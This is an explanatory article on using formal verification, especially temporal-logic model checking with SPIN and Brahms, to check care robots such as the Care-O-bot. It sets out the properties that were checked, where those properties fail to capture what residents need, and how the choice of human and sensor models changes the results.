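# Formal verification of assistive robots and human-robot teams in homes and hospitals

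## Care robots and what formal verification can show

An assistive robot helps a person with daily life or care, for example by reminding them to take a tablet, bringing a drink, leading a patient to the X-ray department or holding out a sleeve. Formal verification uses mathematical techniques to check a precise description of a system, here the robot and the people around it, against precisely stated requirements. *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues, 2019) surveys the use of these techniques on robots. It argues that they are needed because autonomous robots depend on complicated decision-making software and increasingly work where a mistake can hurt somebody, while testing and simulation alone leave too much unchecked. When the person takes part in the task, as in dressing, researchers speak of a human-robot team, and the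 requirements cover what both of them do.

The home helper is the most general assistive robot. It moves around a house or flat, fetches and carries, gives reminders and calls for help. One example is the Care-O-bot, a robot butler whose decision rules researchers have model checked. Different people want different things from a home helper. The Korea Daily's *Care Robots* (2026) names fall prevention for older people and help with mobility for their caregivers. Hospital robots have a narrower job. They carry samples and medicines between departments or guide visitors and patients. They rarely touch anyone, but they share corridors with people who are ill or in a hurry.

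The dressing robot studied in *Plenty to FRET About* (Chakraborty, Rafiq and colleagues, 2026) works in direct contact with the user's body. It identifies the garment, prepares it, approaches the user, guides an arm into the sleeve and finishes the task. Things can go wrong at every stage. The user may move unexpectedly, the garment may get stuck, or the robot may lose track of the user or press too hard. Users are also less able than most people to get out of a robot's way. The journal publisher Frontiers pointed out in its call for papers, *Assuring Safety for Assistive Robots in Health and Social Care*, that a progressive illness changes what a person can do and understand, and therefore how safe a robot is for them, even if the robot stays the same.

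### Where the robots are now

Robots that care for people make up a small part of the robots on sale. Consumers bought close to 20 million service robots in 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics, an industry body, but by far the largest group was for household chores such as cleaning floors and mowing lawns. The federation's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026) puts 2025 sales of professional service robots at almost 250,000. Of these, 117,500 were for transport and logistics, the category nearest to a hospital courier; the federation counts guide robots under hospitality. Buyers also bought about 7,000 full-size humanoids, most of which do specialised work and often need a remote human operator. The federation works from samples and advises against comparing one year's report with another's, so these figures are mainly useful as a guide to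 scale.

The most detailed reports of daily use come from hospitals. Six delivery robots started work in two Moscow hospitals in March 2026 and made more than 4,500 deliveries in three months, most of them for laboratories, according to city government figures reported by the city news agency Moskva in *Ракова сообщила о первых итогах пилота с роботами-доставщиками в больницах Москвы* (2026). The total counts successful deliveries, so it can't be used to calculate a success rate. The robots drove about 630 metres per delivery in one hospital and 190 in the other. In Spain, a robot called TIAGo Delivery has assisted staff at the Hospital de Badalona, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Editorial WR 2025 Service Robots* (2025). In the United States, the food-delivery company Serve Robotics began rolling out a hospital robot, Moxie 2.0, in August 2026, as Vedantam (2026)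 reported in *Serve Robotics Rolls into Hospitals*. Developers in Germany intend to convert Workerbot9, an existing series-built robot, to support nurses and entertain patients, according to Müller in *So soll dieser Roboter künftig Pflegekräfte entlasten und Patienten unterhalten*. The dressing work of Chakraborty and colleagues draws on laboratory experiments.

### The layers of a robot's software

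Robot software usually comes in layers. Motion control turns a command such as "drive to the kitchen door" into motor signals, which it corrects many times a second using feedback. Sensing software turns camera images, laser distance readings and signals from door or bed sensors into facts such as "somebody is in the corridor". The decision layer uses those facts to choose the robot's next task.

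Engineers divide a robot's control software in different ways. *Reducing complexity of autonomous control agents for verifiability* (2016) describes a common arrangement in which, roughly, a deliberator plans, a sequencer steps through the plan and a controller drives the hardware. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2020) divides the software by the kind of reasoning, with reactions at the bottom, rules for normal operation above them, and principles at the top for unusual cases in which the robot has to work out whether to break a rule. A home robot with a rule against entering the bathroom might need that top layer when it hears someone fall behind the door.

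Most verification has targeted the decision layer, partly because it chooses from a finite list of tasks based on a finite list of facts, and a computer can go through the combinations. The position of an arm varies continuously, so its values can't be listed. A traditional way to describe both together is the hybrid automaton, a machine with several modes and a set of differential equations for each. In *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013) argued that such descriptions scale poorly as the decisions become more complicated. They proposed checking the decision layer separately and leaving the motors to control engineers, who have their own methods of analysis. Their other reason was that the decision layer often replaces a human operator, and people want to know whether it would make the same choices as the operator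 given the same information.

Sensing has had less attention, and much of it now relies on machine learning. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026), a research workshop report, describes a trade-off between software that reasons with explicit symbols, which is often more transparent and easier to verify, and learned software, which typically scales better. *Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots* (Azaiez, Anisi and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 181 papers from 2007 to 2024 and found 31 that applied formal methods to a robot with a learned component, a number that is growing. For now, a verified decision layer may well depend on camera-based sensing that has not been verified.

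### Models, properties and a cup

A formal model is a mathematical description of the states a system can be in and the steps it can take between them. The simplest kind has a finite set of states, a starting state, a list of permitted steps, and labels for what is true in each state. A run is an endless sequence of states that begins at the starting state and follows permitted steps.

Often a state has several possible next states with no probabilities assigned to them. This is called nondeterminism, and modellers usually use it to represent people. For example, a person may or may not walk into the corridor, and the tool checks both cases. The part of the formal model that represents the person, the building and the sensors is called the environment model.

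A property is a requirement written as a logical formula that a tool can check against the model. For robots the formula usually comes from temporal logic, which adds operators about time to the ordinary "and", "or" and "not". Two of them do most of the work:

- □p, "always p", is true of a run if p is true in every state of the run.
- ◇p, "eventually p", is true of a run if p is true in at least one of its states.

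A safety property requires that something bad never happens, and is typically written with the operator □. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, and typically needs ◇.

Model checking is an automatic search of every possible run of a formal model for a violation of a property. If no run violates the property φ, the model M satisfies it, written M ⊨ φ. If a run violates φ, the tool returns that run as a counterexample.

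Take a robot that carries a cup of tea from the kitchen to an armchair. Five states will do.

| State | What is true there | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|
| Ready | the cup is on the counter, the gripper is empty | Holding |
| Holding | the gripper has the cup, the wheels are still | Carrying |
| Carrying | *moving*: the robot drives towards the armchair | Delivered, Waiting |
| Waiting | *blocked*: somebody is in the way, the wheels are still | Waiting, Carrying |
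| Delivered | *delivered*: the cup is on the table by the armchair | Delivered |

The nondeterminism is in Carrying, where somebody may step into the robot's path, and in Waiting, where that person may stay or leave.

The safety property is that the robot never moves while somebody is in the way:

□ ¬(moving ∧ blocked)

Here ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and". The model has infinitely many runs, because a run can pass through Waiting any number of times, but only five states. The tool starts at Ready, follows every step, records each state it reaches and stops when it finds no new ones. No state has both labels, so the property holds.

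The liveness property is that the cup arrives:

◇ delivered

The requirement that the robot eventually delivers the cup fails. The tool looks for a reachable loop in which the robot can stay forever without delivering the cup, and it finds one at Waiting. The counterexample is Ready, Holding, Carrying, then Waiting forever. In this run, somebody stays in the hall and the robot keeps waiting.

A designer could now change the robot so that it finds another route or asks the person to move. Alternatively, the designer could add an assumption about the person. Assuming only that whoever blocks the robot always steps aside eventually is too weak, because somebody could get in the way again each time the robot sets off, and the run would alternate between Carrying and Waiting forever. The designer needs the stronger assumption that from some moment on nobody blocks the robot, ◇□¬blocked. Every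 run that meets this assumption reaches Delivered.

Robotics researchers use model checking more than any other formal verification method. Azaiez and colleagues found it in 130 of the 181 papers they reviewed, and temporal logic was the most common language for stating properties. They acknowledge that their search terms included "model checking", which may have raised its share.

### The right model, and enough runs

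Everything so far is verification, which checks whether the model satisfies the property. Validation checks whether the model matches the real robot and whether the property is what its users need. The cup example passes its safety check but would probably fail validation, because the robot in the table stops the moment somebody steps in front of it, and real wheels take time to stop. If the designer adds a sixth state, Braking, between Carrying and Waiting, in which the robot is still moving and somebody is in the way, the tool returns the counterexample Ready, Holding, Carrying, Braking. This more accurate model shows that the requirement was too strict for any physical machine, and the designer has to replace it with something like a maximum stopping distance.

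Real requirements have the same difficulty. Chakraborty and colleagues require the dressing robot to stop moving "immediately" when it loses track of the user. In their notation that means at the same time step, so somebody must decide how long a time step lasts on the real arm. They translated "timely" as 5 time steps in one requirement and 30 seconds in another, on the advice of an expert who had run dressing experiments with people. Model checking cannot show whether 30 seconds is the right figure.

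Testing runs the real robot, or a simulation of it, on a selection of cases. It therefore "shows the presence, not the absence of bugs", as Edsger Dijkstra said in 1969 in a remark quoted by Azaiez and colleagues. A tester who watched the tea robot fifty times might never see anybody block the hall for long. Even a tester who did would eventually have to stop watching, without knowing whether the robot would have waited forever. Model checking covers every run of the model, including the one in which the robot waits forever.

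Model checking also has limits. Every yes-or-no fact in a model can double the number of states, so twenty such facts allow 1,048,576 states and thirty allow more than a billion. Modellers therefore leave things out, and the tool cannot detect faults in what they omit. Physical testing has gaps too, but it uses the real robot in real surroundings. Farrell and colleagues describe a project on a robot arm for grasping space debris in which requirements that looked satisfactory in simulation ran into the limits of the physical hardware. Checking the program itself instead of a separate model can narrow the gap between model and robot, although the robot's surroundings must still be modelled. Dennis and colleagues did this with software that explores every execution of the decision-making code, but such tools are typically much slower than ordinary model checkers.

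### Beyond yes and no

Plain model checking treats a one-in-a-million event and an everyday one alike. Probabilistic model checking assigns probabilities to the steps and computes the probability that a property holds. Suppose that the tea robot gets from Carrying to Delivered nine times in ten and meets somebody the tenth time, and that a person in the way has an even chance of leaving at each step. The probability that the tea arrives within five steps is then 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.945. The probability that it arrives eventually is 1. Somebody could still stand in the hall forever, which is why this property failed in plain model checking, but that run has probability zero. Requirements can also contain probabilities. Chakraborty and colleagues turned "a high level of accuracy" in detecting a possible collision into a probability of at least 0.9. For a care robot, the hard part is estimating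 the input probabilities, such as how often people block a hall. Where no figure exists, the modeller can leave that choice nondeterministic, and the tool computes the lowest and highest probability over all the ways the person might behave.

Statistical model checking estimates the probability of an event from many simulated runs. It suits models that are too large or complicated for exact computation, because the number of runs depends on the precision wanted, not on the size of the model. By a standard bound, an estimate within ε of the true value with confidence 1 − δ needs at most ln(2/δ) / (2ε²) runs, rounded up. An error of one percentage point at 95% confidence requires 18,445 runs by this bound, and halving the error takes four times as many. Sampling can miss rare events. If an accident happens in one run in 100,000, there is about an 83% chance that none of those 18,445 runs contains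 it. The simulator also needs a rule or a probability for every choice, so the method cannot cover everything the person might do, which plain model checking can.

In runtime verification, a small program called a monitor compares what the robot senses and does with the property as events happen. Farrell and colleagues recommend checking at run time where no adequate model exists at design time, and their case studies include a monitor for the distance between a factory robot and a human operator in a simulated warehouse. A monitor checks only the current run, so its results don't cover other possible runs. It can detect a breach of a safety property as it happens, which may be too late to protect the person unless the property leaves a margin. It can never detect a breach of a pure liveness property such as "the robot eventually delivers the tea", because however long the monitor has waited,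 the robot might still deliver it. Engineers who want to monitor delivery have to set a deadline, which turns the requirement into a safety property such as "the robot is never more than ten minutes late".

### What a result depends on

Every result of formal verification is conditional. The property holds of the model, under the model's assumptions. Farrell and colleagues describe the usual form of a specification as assumption and guarantee: if certain things are true of the surroundings, the system guarantees certain others. For the cup that reads

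(◇□¬blocked) → ◇delivered

or in words, if from some moment on nobody gets in the way, the tea arrives. The five-state model satisfies this formula. But the model also contains assumptions that are nowhere in the formula. Its gripper never drops the cup and its battery never runs out. Its sensors notice everybody who is there.

Dennis and colleagues worried about assumptions of this second sort, which can lie so deep in a model that users, and sometimes the modellers, do not know about them. They therefore modelled as little of the world as possible. They had the model checker feed the decision layer every combination of facts that the sensors could report, true or false, and wrote any further assumption about the world as a separate, explicit formula. This approach gives a weaker conclusion. Instead of □¬bad, "nothing bad ever happens", they check □B¬bad, where B means "the robot believes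 that".

A robot that drives over a foot because its laser scans above ankle height has satisfied the second formula but violated the first, since it believed the way was clear. Getting from the second formula to the first requires showing how often the robot's beliefs are true, which means measuring how its sensors perform around real feet and furniture.

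## Modelling a home robot and its human team-mates

The tea robot's model treated the person only as a possible obstacle. Many requirements on a care robot need a model of a person who asks for things, forgets things and may know something the robot doesn't. For example, the requirement that a carer comes within two hours if Bob misses his tablets involves two people, a robot and perhaps a house with sensors. Whether it holds depends on who has told whom about the missed tablets. Computer scientists at the University of Liverpool have modelled such a household as a team of agents. An agent here is anything that chooses its actions using its own information, so Bob, his carer, the robot and the house are all agents.

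### Brahms

The Liverpool group wrote its models in Brahms, a language for describing how people and machines work together. Brahms began in the early 1990s as a tool for studying business processes, partly at the New York telephone company NYNEX. Its designers, Sierhuis, Clancey and van Hoof, explain in *Brahms* that their earlier software could only show work as an official flow of tasks and had no good way to represent people who do several things at once or help each other informally. Development later moved to NASA, which used Brahms for teams of astronauts and robots. According to Ejenta, the company that now licenses the language, a robot in a 2004 field test in Utah followed geologists about 150 metres through a narrow canyon and took photographs on spoken command.

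A Brahms model separates facts from beliefs. A fact is what is true in the modelled world, and a belief is a value that an agent has stored about that world. The two can differ, so Bob may believe that he has taken his tablets when they are still on the tray. Sierhuis and colleagues wanted this separation because people often misread a situation and then act on the mistake. Beliefs also change as agents move. When the robot leaves the kitchen, anyone still there loses their belief about where it is, and anyone in the room it enters gains one.

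Agents act through workframes, which are rules with a condition, called a guard, and a list of steps. When the guard matches the agent's beliefs, the agent can carry out the steps, which may be to move somewhere, send a message, spend time on some other task or update a belief. If several workframes are possible, the one with the highest priority runs first. A workframe can also contain detectables, which detect a change in the facts, pass it to the agent as a new belief and, if the modeller wants, stop the workframe.

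In Brahms, moving changes an agent's location, and sending a message changes what other agents believe. Other tasks are modelled as a "primitive activity", which only takes up time. If an agent spends 400 time units on a primitive activity called "dig hole", the model contains no hole afterwards unless the modeller adds a step to record one. Such a task therefore always succeeds unless the modeller includes a way for it to fail.

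On its own, Brahms can only simulate a model, one run at a time. To model check Brahms models, the Liverpool group first had to define exactly what each part of the language does. Stocker, Sierhuis and colleagues wrote the first formal semantics for Brahms, a set of mathematical rules for how the agents, their beliefs and the clock change at each step. Stocker then built a translator that converts a Brahms model into Java data structures and then into Promela, the input language of the SPIN model checker. SPIN has been publicly available since 1991, and engineers have used it on telephone switches, flood barriers and space missions.

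Nobody has proved the translator correct. Dixon explains in *Towards Verification of Domestic Robot Assistants* that Brahms is proprietary and the group had no access to its source code. Instead, they developed the semantics with the designer of Brahms, read through the translator's Java code, and compared runs in SPIN with runs in Brahms. That is reasonable evidence, but strictly speaking, a SPIN result applies only to the Promela version of the household.

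### Bob and his carer

Stocker, Dennis and colleagues (2012), in *Verifying Brahms Human-Robot Teamwork Models*, tested the translator on a domestic robot helper. Stocker's doctoral thesis, *Towards the Formal Verification of Human-Agent-Robot Teamwork* (2013), gives the details. In the invented household, Bob has dementia and mostly watches television. The robot cooks, clears the plates, brings medicine and answers the door. The house tracks where Bob is and reminds him to flush the toilet. A care worker is busy elsewhere until called. Another agent decides whether and when a fire breaks out, and a clock ends the run after 20 hours.

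The medicine routine shows how information travels through the team. The robot puts the tablets on Bob's tray and checks every hour whether he has taken them. If he hasn't, it reminds him and counts the reminder. After two reminders it notifies the house, which notifies the care worker. The care worker finishes their current job, comes over, rings the bell and gives Bob his medicine. In the model, the care worker always succeeds.

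Stocker wrote eleven properties about fire, the toilet, meals and medicine. SPIN verified nine of them, taking from 30 seconds to 14 minutes each. Stocker made another property false on purpose to check that SPIN could find a violation, which it did in about seven minutes. SPIN could verify the remaining property, that the care worker arrives within two hours of the call, as long as the care worker's other duties took less than two hours. This is probably the most useful of the eleven results for somebody planning a care service, because it gives them a condition to check the care worker's timetable against.

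Stocker wanted to check that whenever Bob is on the toilet, somebody eventually flushes it. This property also holds in any run where Bob never goes to the toilet, so Stocker followed good practice and added a second property to check that Bob does go at some point.

Other formulas fit their purpose less well. Stocker designed one to test whether the robot reminds Bob when he forgets his medicine. The thesis puts it into English as a statement that Bob will eventually believe he has taken it. The formula itself is

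□(a → ◇¬b)

where a means that Bob believes he has his medication and b means that the robot believes he has not taken it. So SPIN checked that the robot eventually stops believing that Bob has missed his medicine. A run in which the robot never reminds him and the care worker happens to turn up with the tablets would satisfy the formula.

The thesis also models a hospital scenario with twelve agents: five patients, two nurses, a doctor, three digital assistants and a robot. Some tasks are joint, so a nurse who has to turn a patient in bed waits for the robot to help. One requirement was that no patient's water jug stays low for more than an hour, and SPIN reported a violation. The robot had taken a jug away and filled it, but the modelled patient did not notice that it was gone, went on drinking, and reset the water level to nearly empty, as the patient believed it was. The fault was in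 the model and did not reflect how a real robot would behave. Stocker corrected it, then found that the monitoring system could time only one jug at a time and corrected that too, after which the property held.

The hospital model came close to the limits of the method. Stocker put one patient at risk of a heart attack and gradually added moments at which the attack might or might not happen. With three such moments, SPIN used all the available memory.

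### The Robot House and its 31 rules

Bob's robot existed only in the model, but *Formal Verification of an Autonomous Personal Robotic Assistant* (Webster, Dixon and colleagues, 2014) applied the same tools to a real robot and the rules that controlled it. *Toward Reliable Autonomous Robotic Assistants Through Formal Verification* (Webster, Dixon and colleagues, 2015) is a fuller version of that work. The robot was a Care-O-bot, made by the German research institute Fraunhofer IPA, with a three-fingered gripper on its arm, a tray, coloured lights and a synthetic voice. It worked in the Robot House, an ordinary three-bedroom house near Hatfield that the University of Hertfordshire uses for experiments with people and robots. More than 50 sensors in the house detect, for example, whether the fridge door is open, whether somebody is sitting in a chair and whether the toilet is flushing.

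The Care-O-bot's decision layer is a database of rules, 31 by default. Each rule has a guard and a list of actions that the robot performs only if the guard is true. There are rules for answering the doorbell and for reminding somebody to take medicine. The verification did not cover the lower-level software that finds a route through the house and steers around furniture. In the model, the robot just moves from one place to another.

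The rule for lowering the tray is a short example. In the database, its guard is two queries that check whether the tray is raised and whether it is empty. The researchers rewrote the rule by hand, first in IF-THEN form and then as a Brahms workframe.

| Meaning | Database rule | IF-THEN form | Brahms workframe |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the tray is raised | variable 500 has value 1 | `tray_is_raised` | `trayIsRaised = true` |
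| and the tray is empty | variable 504 has value 1 | `tray_is_empty` | `trayIsEmpty = true` |
| turn the light yellow (robot in motion) | `light,0,yellow` | `set_light(yellow)` | conclude that the light is yellow |
| lower the tray and wait | `tray,0,down,,wait` | `move_tray(lowered_position)`, `wait()` | `lowerTray()`, `wait()` |
| turn the light white (robot still) and wait | `light,0,white,,wait` | `set_light(white)`, `wait()` | conclude that the light is white, `wait()` |
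| record that the tray is not raised | `cond,0,500,0` | `set(tray_is_raised,false)` | conclude `trayIsRaised = false` |
| record that the tray is lowered | `cond,0,501,1` | `set(tray_is_lowered,true)` | conclude `trayIsLowered = true` |

In Brahms, "conclude" means to update a belief. The workframe also has a priority and a setting that lets the agent use it more than once. The columns match almost line by line. This was a large part of the reason for choosing Brahms, because changing a rule less in translation introduces fewer mistakes. The translation does change `lowerTray()`, which becomes a primitive activity that only takes up a little time. The modelled tray cannot jam halfway, and the robot always ends up believing that the tray is down.

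Most rules became one workframe each, but a rule in which the robot asks the person a question needed several. For example, when somebody is on the sofa and the television is on, the Care-O-bot goes over and asks whether they would like to watch together. The person can choose from three answers on a tablet: watch television, go back to the charging station, or carry on with the current task. One workframe has the robot ask the question and another handles the reply. In the 2015 model the person always tells the robot to watch television, so SPIN never explored the other two replies.

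Dixon, a co-author of both papers, mentions a bigger omission in this first model of the Care-O-bot. The robot's real rules have priorities, and a more urgent behaviour can interrupt one already under way. Brahms could represent both, but the model left them out, so verifying it could not show, for instance, that an interruption at the wrong moment makes the robot abandon an errand for good.

### The person and the robot's beliefs about them

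The 2015 scenario runs from noon to 9 p.m. Each hour, the person sits down to watch television, goes to the living room, goes to the kitchen, sends the robot to the kitchen, sends it to the living room, or does nothing. At 5 p.m. they need their medicine. The robot's rules leave it no choices, so all the branching comes from this model of the environment. Webster and colleagues later replaced it with more detailed models.

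In Brahms, the person's choice is a list of five workframes, tried in order. Each takes effect with a given probability, and if none does, the person does nothing that hour. The exact percentages affect Brahms's simulation of an afternoon but not verification in SPIN. *Formal Verification of Astronaut-Rover Teams for Planetary Surface Operations*, a later application of the same method by Webster, Dennis and colleagues, points out that the model checker explores both outcomes for any value other than 0% or 100%. Verification therefore treats the probabilities as nondeterministic choices, and its results don't measure how likely anything is.

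The requirements are about what the agents believe, so the translator adds the belief operator B to temporal logic. Because the model has several agents, each use of B has to include the agent who holds the belief, as in B(robot, x). Beliefs can be nested. Suppose the person uses the tablet to send the robot to the kitchen. Then B(person, kitchenOrder) is true, meaning that the person believes they have given the order. If the message gets through, B(robot, B(person, kitchenOrder)) is also true, meaning that the robot believes that the person believes they have given the order.

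SPIN has no built-in notion of belief. The translator therefore stores beliefs in arrays, which are numbered rows of values. Each yes-or-no attribute gets one array, with a true-or-false entry for every agent and object in the model. For an attribute x that belongs to the person, two of the entries are:

| Belief | Where the translator stores it |
|---|---|
| B(person, x) | `Person_x[person]` |
| B(robot, B(person, x)) | `Person_x[cob]` |

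The label `cob` is short for Care-O-bot. If the order got lost on the way, the first entry would be true and the second false. SPIN can easily check a nested belief by looking up one value. However, because the array for the robot's own location has only one entry per agent, it can store where the person believes the robot is, but not what the robot believes about that belief. A robot coming up behind somebody with a hot drink ought to take into account whether they know it is there, and this representation cannot express that.

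### Four properties

Webster and colleagues checked four properties in 2015. The names inside the formulas are slightly simplified here.

**Kitchen.** Whenever the robot believes that the person has ordered it to the kitchen, it eventually believes that it is there.

□( B(robot, B(person, kitchenOrder)) → ◇B(robot, location = kitchen) )

**Sofa.** The same for an order to go to the living-room sofa.

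□( B(robot, B(person, sofaOrder)) → ◇B(robot, location = sofa) )

If the house believes that somebody has been on the sofa for at least an hour and that the television is drawing more than 10 watts, and the robot believes that it has not yet asked about watching television, then the robot eventually goes to the sofa and asks.

□( (B(house, sofaOccupied1Hour) ∧ B(house, tvPower > 10) ∧ B(robot, ¬asked)) → ◇(B(robot, location = sofa) ∧ B(robot, asked)) )

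**Medicine.** Whenever the clock reaches 5 p.m., the robot eventually believes that the medicine is due.

□( B(clock, time = 5 p.m.) → ◇B(robot, medicineDue) )

SPIN found no violation of any of them. The kitchen, sofa and medicine properties each required searching 302,160 states, which took just under 10 seconds on a laptop. The television property required 576,317 states and 18 seconds. The state counts differ, even though the household was the same, because SPIN searches the model together with a small automaton built from each formula, and the television formula produces a more complicated one.

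The 2014 study needed more states and memory, with 652,573 states for the three simpler properties, 746,497 for an earlier form of the television property, and roughly 10 gigabytes of memory for each check, compared with 0.4 in 2015. Webster and colleagues attributed the reduction to a SPIN option called hash compression. Some of the remaining states are probably bookkeeping. When Stocker compared a translated model of a simple counting task with a version written directly in Promela, the translated one took far more resources to check because it also had to step through the loop counters and temporary variables of the Brahms semantics. Memory could therefore run out sooner than the size of the household would suggest, and in 2014 Webster and colleagues expected adding more rules to have that effect.

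### What the formulas leave out

All four properties have the form □(p → ◇q), "whenever p, eventually q", which sets no deadline. A robot ordered to the kitchen at noon satisfies the kitchen property even if it arrives at ten to nine. The form is also satisfied if p never happens. Stocker therefore checked separately that Bob goes to the toilet, but the Care-O-bot properties have no accompanying check of this kind. This matters little for the kitchen and sofa properties, because the person's options every hour include sending the robot somewhere.

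The need behind those two properties is that the robot should do as it is told. They cover the part of this that begins once the robot believes it has an order. If the order never reaches the robot, nothing in the formula has gone wrong, although the person would certainly think so. The formulas also handle a change of mind badly. Somebody who sends the robot to the kitchen and a minute later calls it to the sofa wants it at the sofa, yet the kitchen property still requires a visit to the kitchen at some point. It would be closer to the need to write

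□( B(robot, B(person, kitchenOrder)) → ◇(B(robot, location = kitchen) ∨ orderWithdrawn) )

where ∨ means "or".

The television property is meant to keep the person socially active. It would also be satisfied if the robot questioned someone who had fallen asleep in front of the screen, because the sofa would still be occupied and the television would use the same power. Webster and colleagues added the one-hour condition so that the robot would ask at most once an hour. But the formula only specifies when the robot must ask, so a robot that asked every five minutes could also satisfy it. Limiting how often the robot asks requires a safety property, such as "the robot never asks twice within an hour".

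The gap between what the person needs and what was checked is largest for the medicine property, where it could also do the most harm. The person needs to take the right medicine at about the right time. The researchers narrowed this to a requirement that the robot remind the person, then checked only that the robot comes to believe the medicine is due. A robot that formed this belief at 5 p.m. but gave no reminder all evening would satisfy the formula. Later in the 2015 paper, Webster and colleagues write that they have shown that the robot will always remind the person, but the formula doesn't establish that. The model may well behave that way, because the robot has a reminder rule, but the researchers didn't use SPIN to check it.

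Two more formulas would cover most of the remaining distance:

□( B(robot, medicineDue) → ◇reminded )

□( reminded → ◇(taken ∨ carerTold) )

The second one needs a modelled person who sometimes ignores a reminder, as Bob does, and somebody to call when that happens. Both would need deadlines in practice. The medicine property does not prevent the robot from believing that medicine is due when the person has already had it, and an extra reminder could lead somebody with a poor memory to take a double dose. There should also be a safety property to rule out such reminders, such as □¬(takenToday ∧ reminding) for a medicine taken once a day.

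Reminders can also conflict. The Robot House lets residents add their own behaviours, and Dixon gives the example of a person who asks for two reminders at 2 p.m., one about a favourite television programme and one about medicine. Only one behaviour can run at a time, so the medicine reminder might never happen. A check of the 31 default rules would not find this problem, because it comes from a rule the resident adds.

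Stocker's scenario follows the medicine from the tray to the carer's arrival, in an invented household. The Care-O-bot study by Webster and colleagues covers much less of that sequence, but it uses rules from a working robot. They acknowledged in their 2014 paper that the properties they checked came from the engineering requirements of the robot and the house, and that many requirements would have to come from the people who use such robots.

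All four properties concern beliefs, and the 2015 study connects these to the real house only by assuming that the sensors are completely accurate, so that if x is true, every agent believes x. Under this assumption, "the robot believes that it is in the kitchen" is equivalent to "the robot is in the kitchen". Taken literally, the assumption also removes most of the reason for modelling beliefs separately, since the person, the robot and the house can never disagree. The person's order always arrives, and the sensors never register a heavy bag on the sofa as somebody sitting there.

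Brahms can also model less reliable sensors. Each detectable has a certainty, which is 100% in Stocker's examples. With a lower value, the agent would sometimes miss a change in the facts. If the sofa sensor could fail in this way, the house might never register that somebody had sat down. The television property would still hold, because its condition refers to what the house believes, but the person would not be asked. Verification would reveal this failure only if the condition referred to the fact that somebody is on the sofa.

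## How assumptions about the person and the house change the verdict

All four Care-O-bot properties held in a modelled household where nobody rang the doorbell and one person had six options each hour. SPIN never explored runs in which the resident goes to bed, leaves the house or has visitors. The Liverpool and Hertfordshire researchers also checked the robot's 31 default rules against other models of the house, and the robot passed in some and failed in another.

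### One resident's log

Webster and colleagues collected data from a person who lived in the Robot House for about four days and 11 hours. Software inferred the person's activities from the house's 59 sensors. For example, it recorded the person as in bed if the bed sensor was on, and as asleep if the bedroom lamp had also been off for at least five seconds. The resulting log has 569 entries, each giving an activity, a time and whether the activity was starting or finishing. The researchers used the log to build three new models of the person.

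One model replays the log exactly, so the modelled person starts preparing food and a hot drink at 9:07:06 a.m., as the log records. Brahms simulated the whole log in ten seconds, but the translated version was too big for SPIN, which accepts at most 255 of the symbolic names that the translator uses to track agents. SPIN could check at most the first 21 hours of the log, from 11:03 p.m. to about 8 p.m. the next day, which include one 5 p.m. medicine time.

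Webster and colleagues acknowledge that checking the replay amounts to checking a single run, because it contains no choices. They suggest using it to validate the model by watching the real robot through the same 21 hours. If a property held in the model but failed in the house, the model would be wrong. They do not report having made this comparison.

Another model lets the person choose freely from 26 activities, 22 from the log and four from the original model. It allows only one activity at a time, but the researchers then noticed that activities in the log overlap. Somebody using the toilet, for example, is also in the bathroom. They therefore wrote a program to collect every set of activities that happened at the same time. It found 133, including one in which the resident was sitting in the dining area, having a meal and taking medicine. In the last of the new models, the person chooses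 from these combinations.

All four properties held in every model. The figures below are for the kitchen property.

| Model of the person | Options | States | Time | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6 | 302,160 | 9.9 s | 0.4 GB |
| Replay of 21 hours | none | 114,501 | 8.4 s | 1.5 GB |
| Single activities | 26 | 1,122,836 | 107 s | 1.2 GB |
| Combinations of activities | 133 | 4,470,619 | 872 s | 5.4 GB |

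Increasing the number of options from six to 133 multiplied the states by 15 and the time by 88. Going from 26 to 133 multiplied the memory by more than four, and another increase of that size would have needed about 23 gigabytes on a laptop that had 16. Allowing all 4,194,304 combinations of the 22 logged activities would have been far worse. Luckeneder (2022), in *Approaches to cyber-physical model model-checking*, says this exponential growth, known as state-space explosion, is one reason software that controls physical machines is so hard to verify.

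Webster and colleagues argue that modelling the person in several ways gives more confidence than any one model could. That is fair for the person's behaviour, but all four models described the robot in the same way, without priorities or interruptions, so they could not reveal faults in how the robot handles either.

The kitchen and sofa properties may hold in the replay only because nothing triggers them. Both apply when the person gives an order on a tablet, but the log consists of activities that the software inferred from sensors. If the log contains no orders, neither does the replay. The two properties may also hold untriggered in the 133 combinations. Webster and colleagues do not say whether they added the orders back.

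### Priorities and interruptions

Dixon, Webster and colleagues had already reached a different verdict on the default rules in *The fridge door is open* (2014), published a year before these refinements. They translated the rules by hand into the input language of another model checker, NuSMV, and changed the models of the robot and the house.

They added the robot's task priorities and interruptions, which the Brahms model had left out. Each of the Care-O-bot's tasks has a priority between 0 and 90. When the conditions for several tasks are true, the robot performs the one with the highest priority. It normally finishes a task it has started, but it abandons an interruptible task as soon as a more urgent one becomes possible.

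| Task | Priority | Interruptible |
|---|---|---|
| Reset the medicine reminder for the day | 90 | no |
| Register that the doorbell has rung, or cancel this | 80 | no |
| Allow another fridge warning | 80 | no |
| Announce the doorbell | 70 | no |
| Warn that the fridge door is open | 60 | no |
| Remind the person about medicine | 50 | yes |
| Go to the kitchen, sofa, table or charger, or wait | 40 | yes |
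| Continue watching television | 35 | yes |
| Offer to watch television | 30 | yes |
| Sleep | 10 | yes |

The order of priorities is worth validating. The robot's response to an open fridge door outranks the medicine reminder and can interrupt it halfway, which a carer might not have chosen.

Dixon and colleagues left the person out of their model of the house and let the sensors for the fridge door, doorbell, television and sofa switch on or off at any step, so several tasks could become possible at once. Four of the seven properties they checked failed.

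| Property | Result |
|---|---|
| If the fridge door is open and the robot has not given a warning, it eventually goes to the living room and gives one | fails |
| The same, if the robot has also selected the warning as its task | holds |
| If the person orders the robot to the kitchen, it eventually gets there | fails |
| The same, if the robot also selects that task at some point | fails |
| If the sofa is occupied, the television is on and the robot has not been watching television for an hour, it eventually goes to the sofa and offers to watch | fails |
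| If the robot starts to raise its tray, the tray eventually goes up and the robot then records this | holds |
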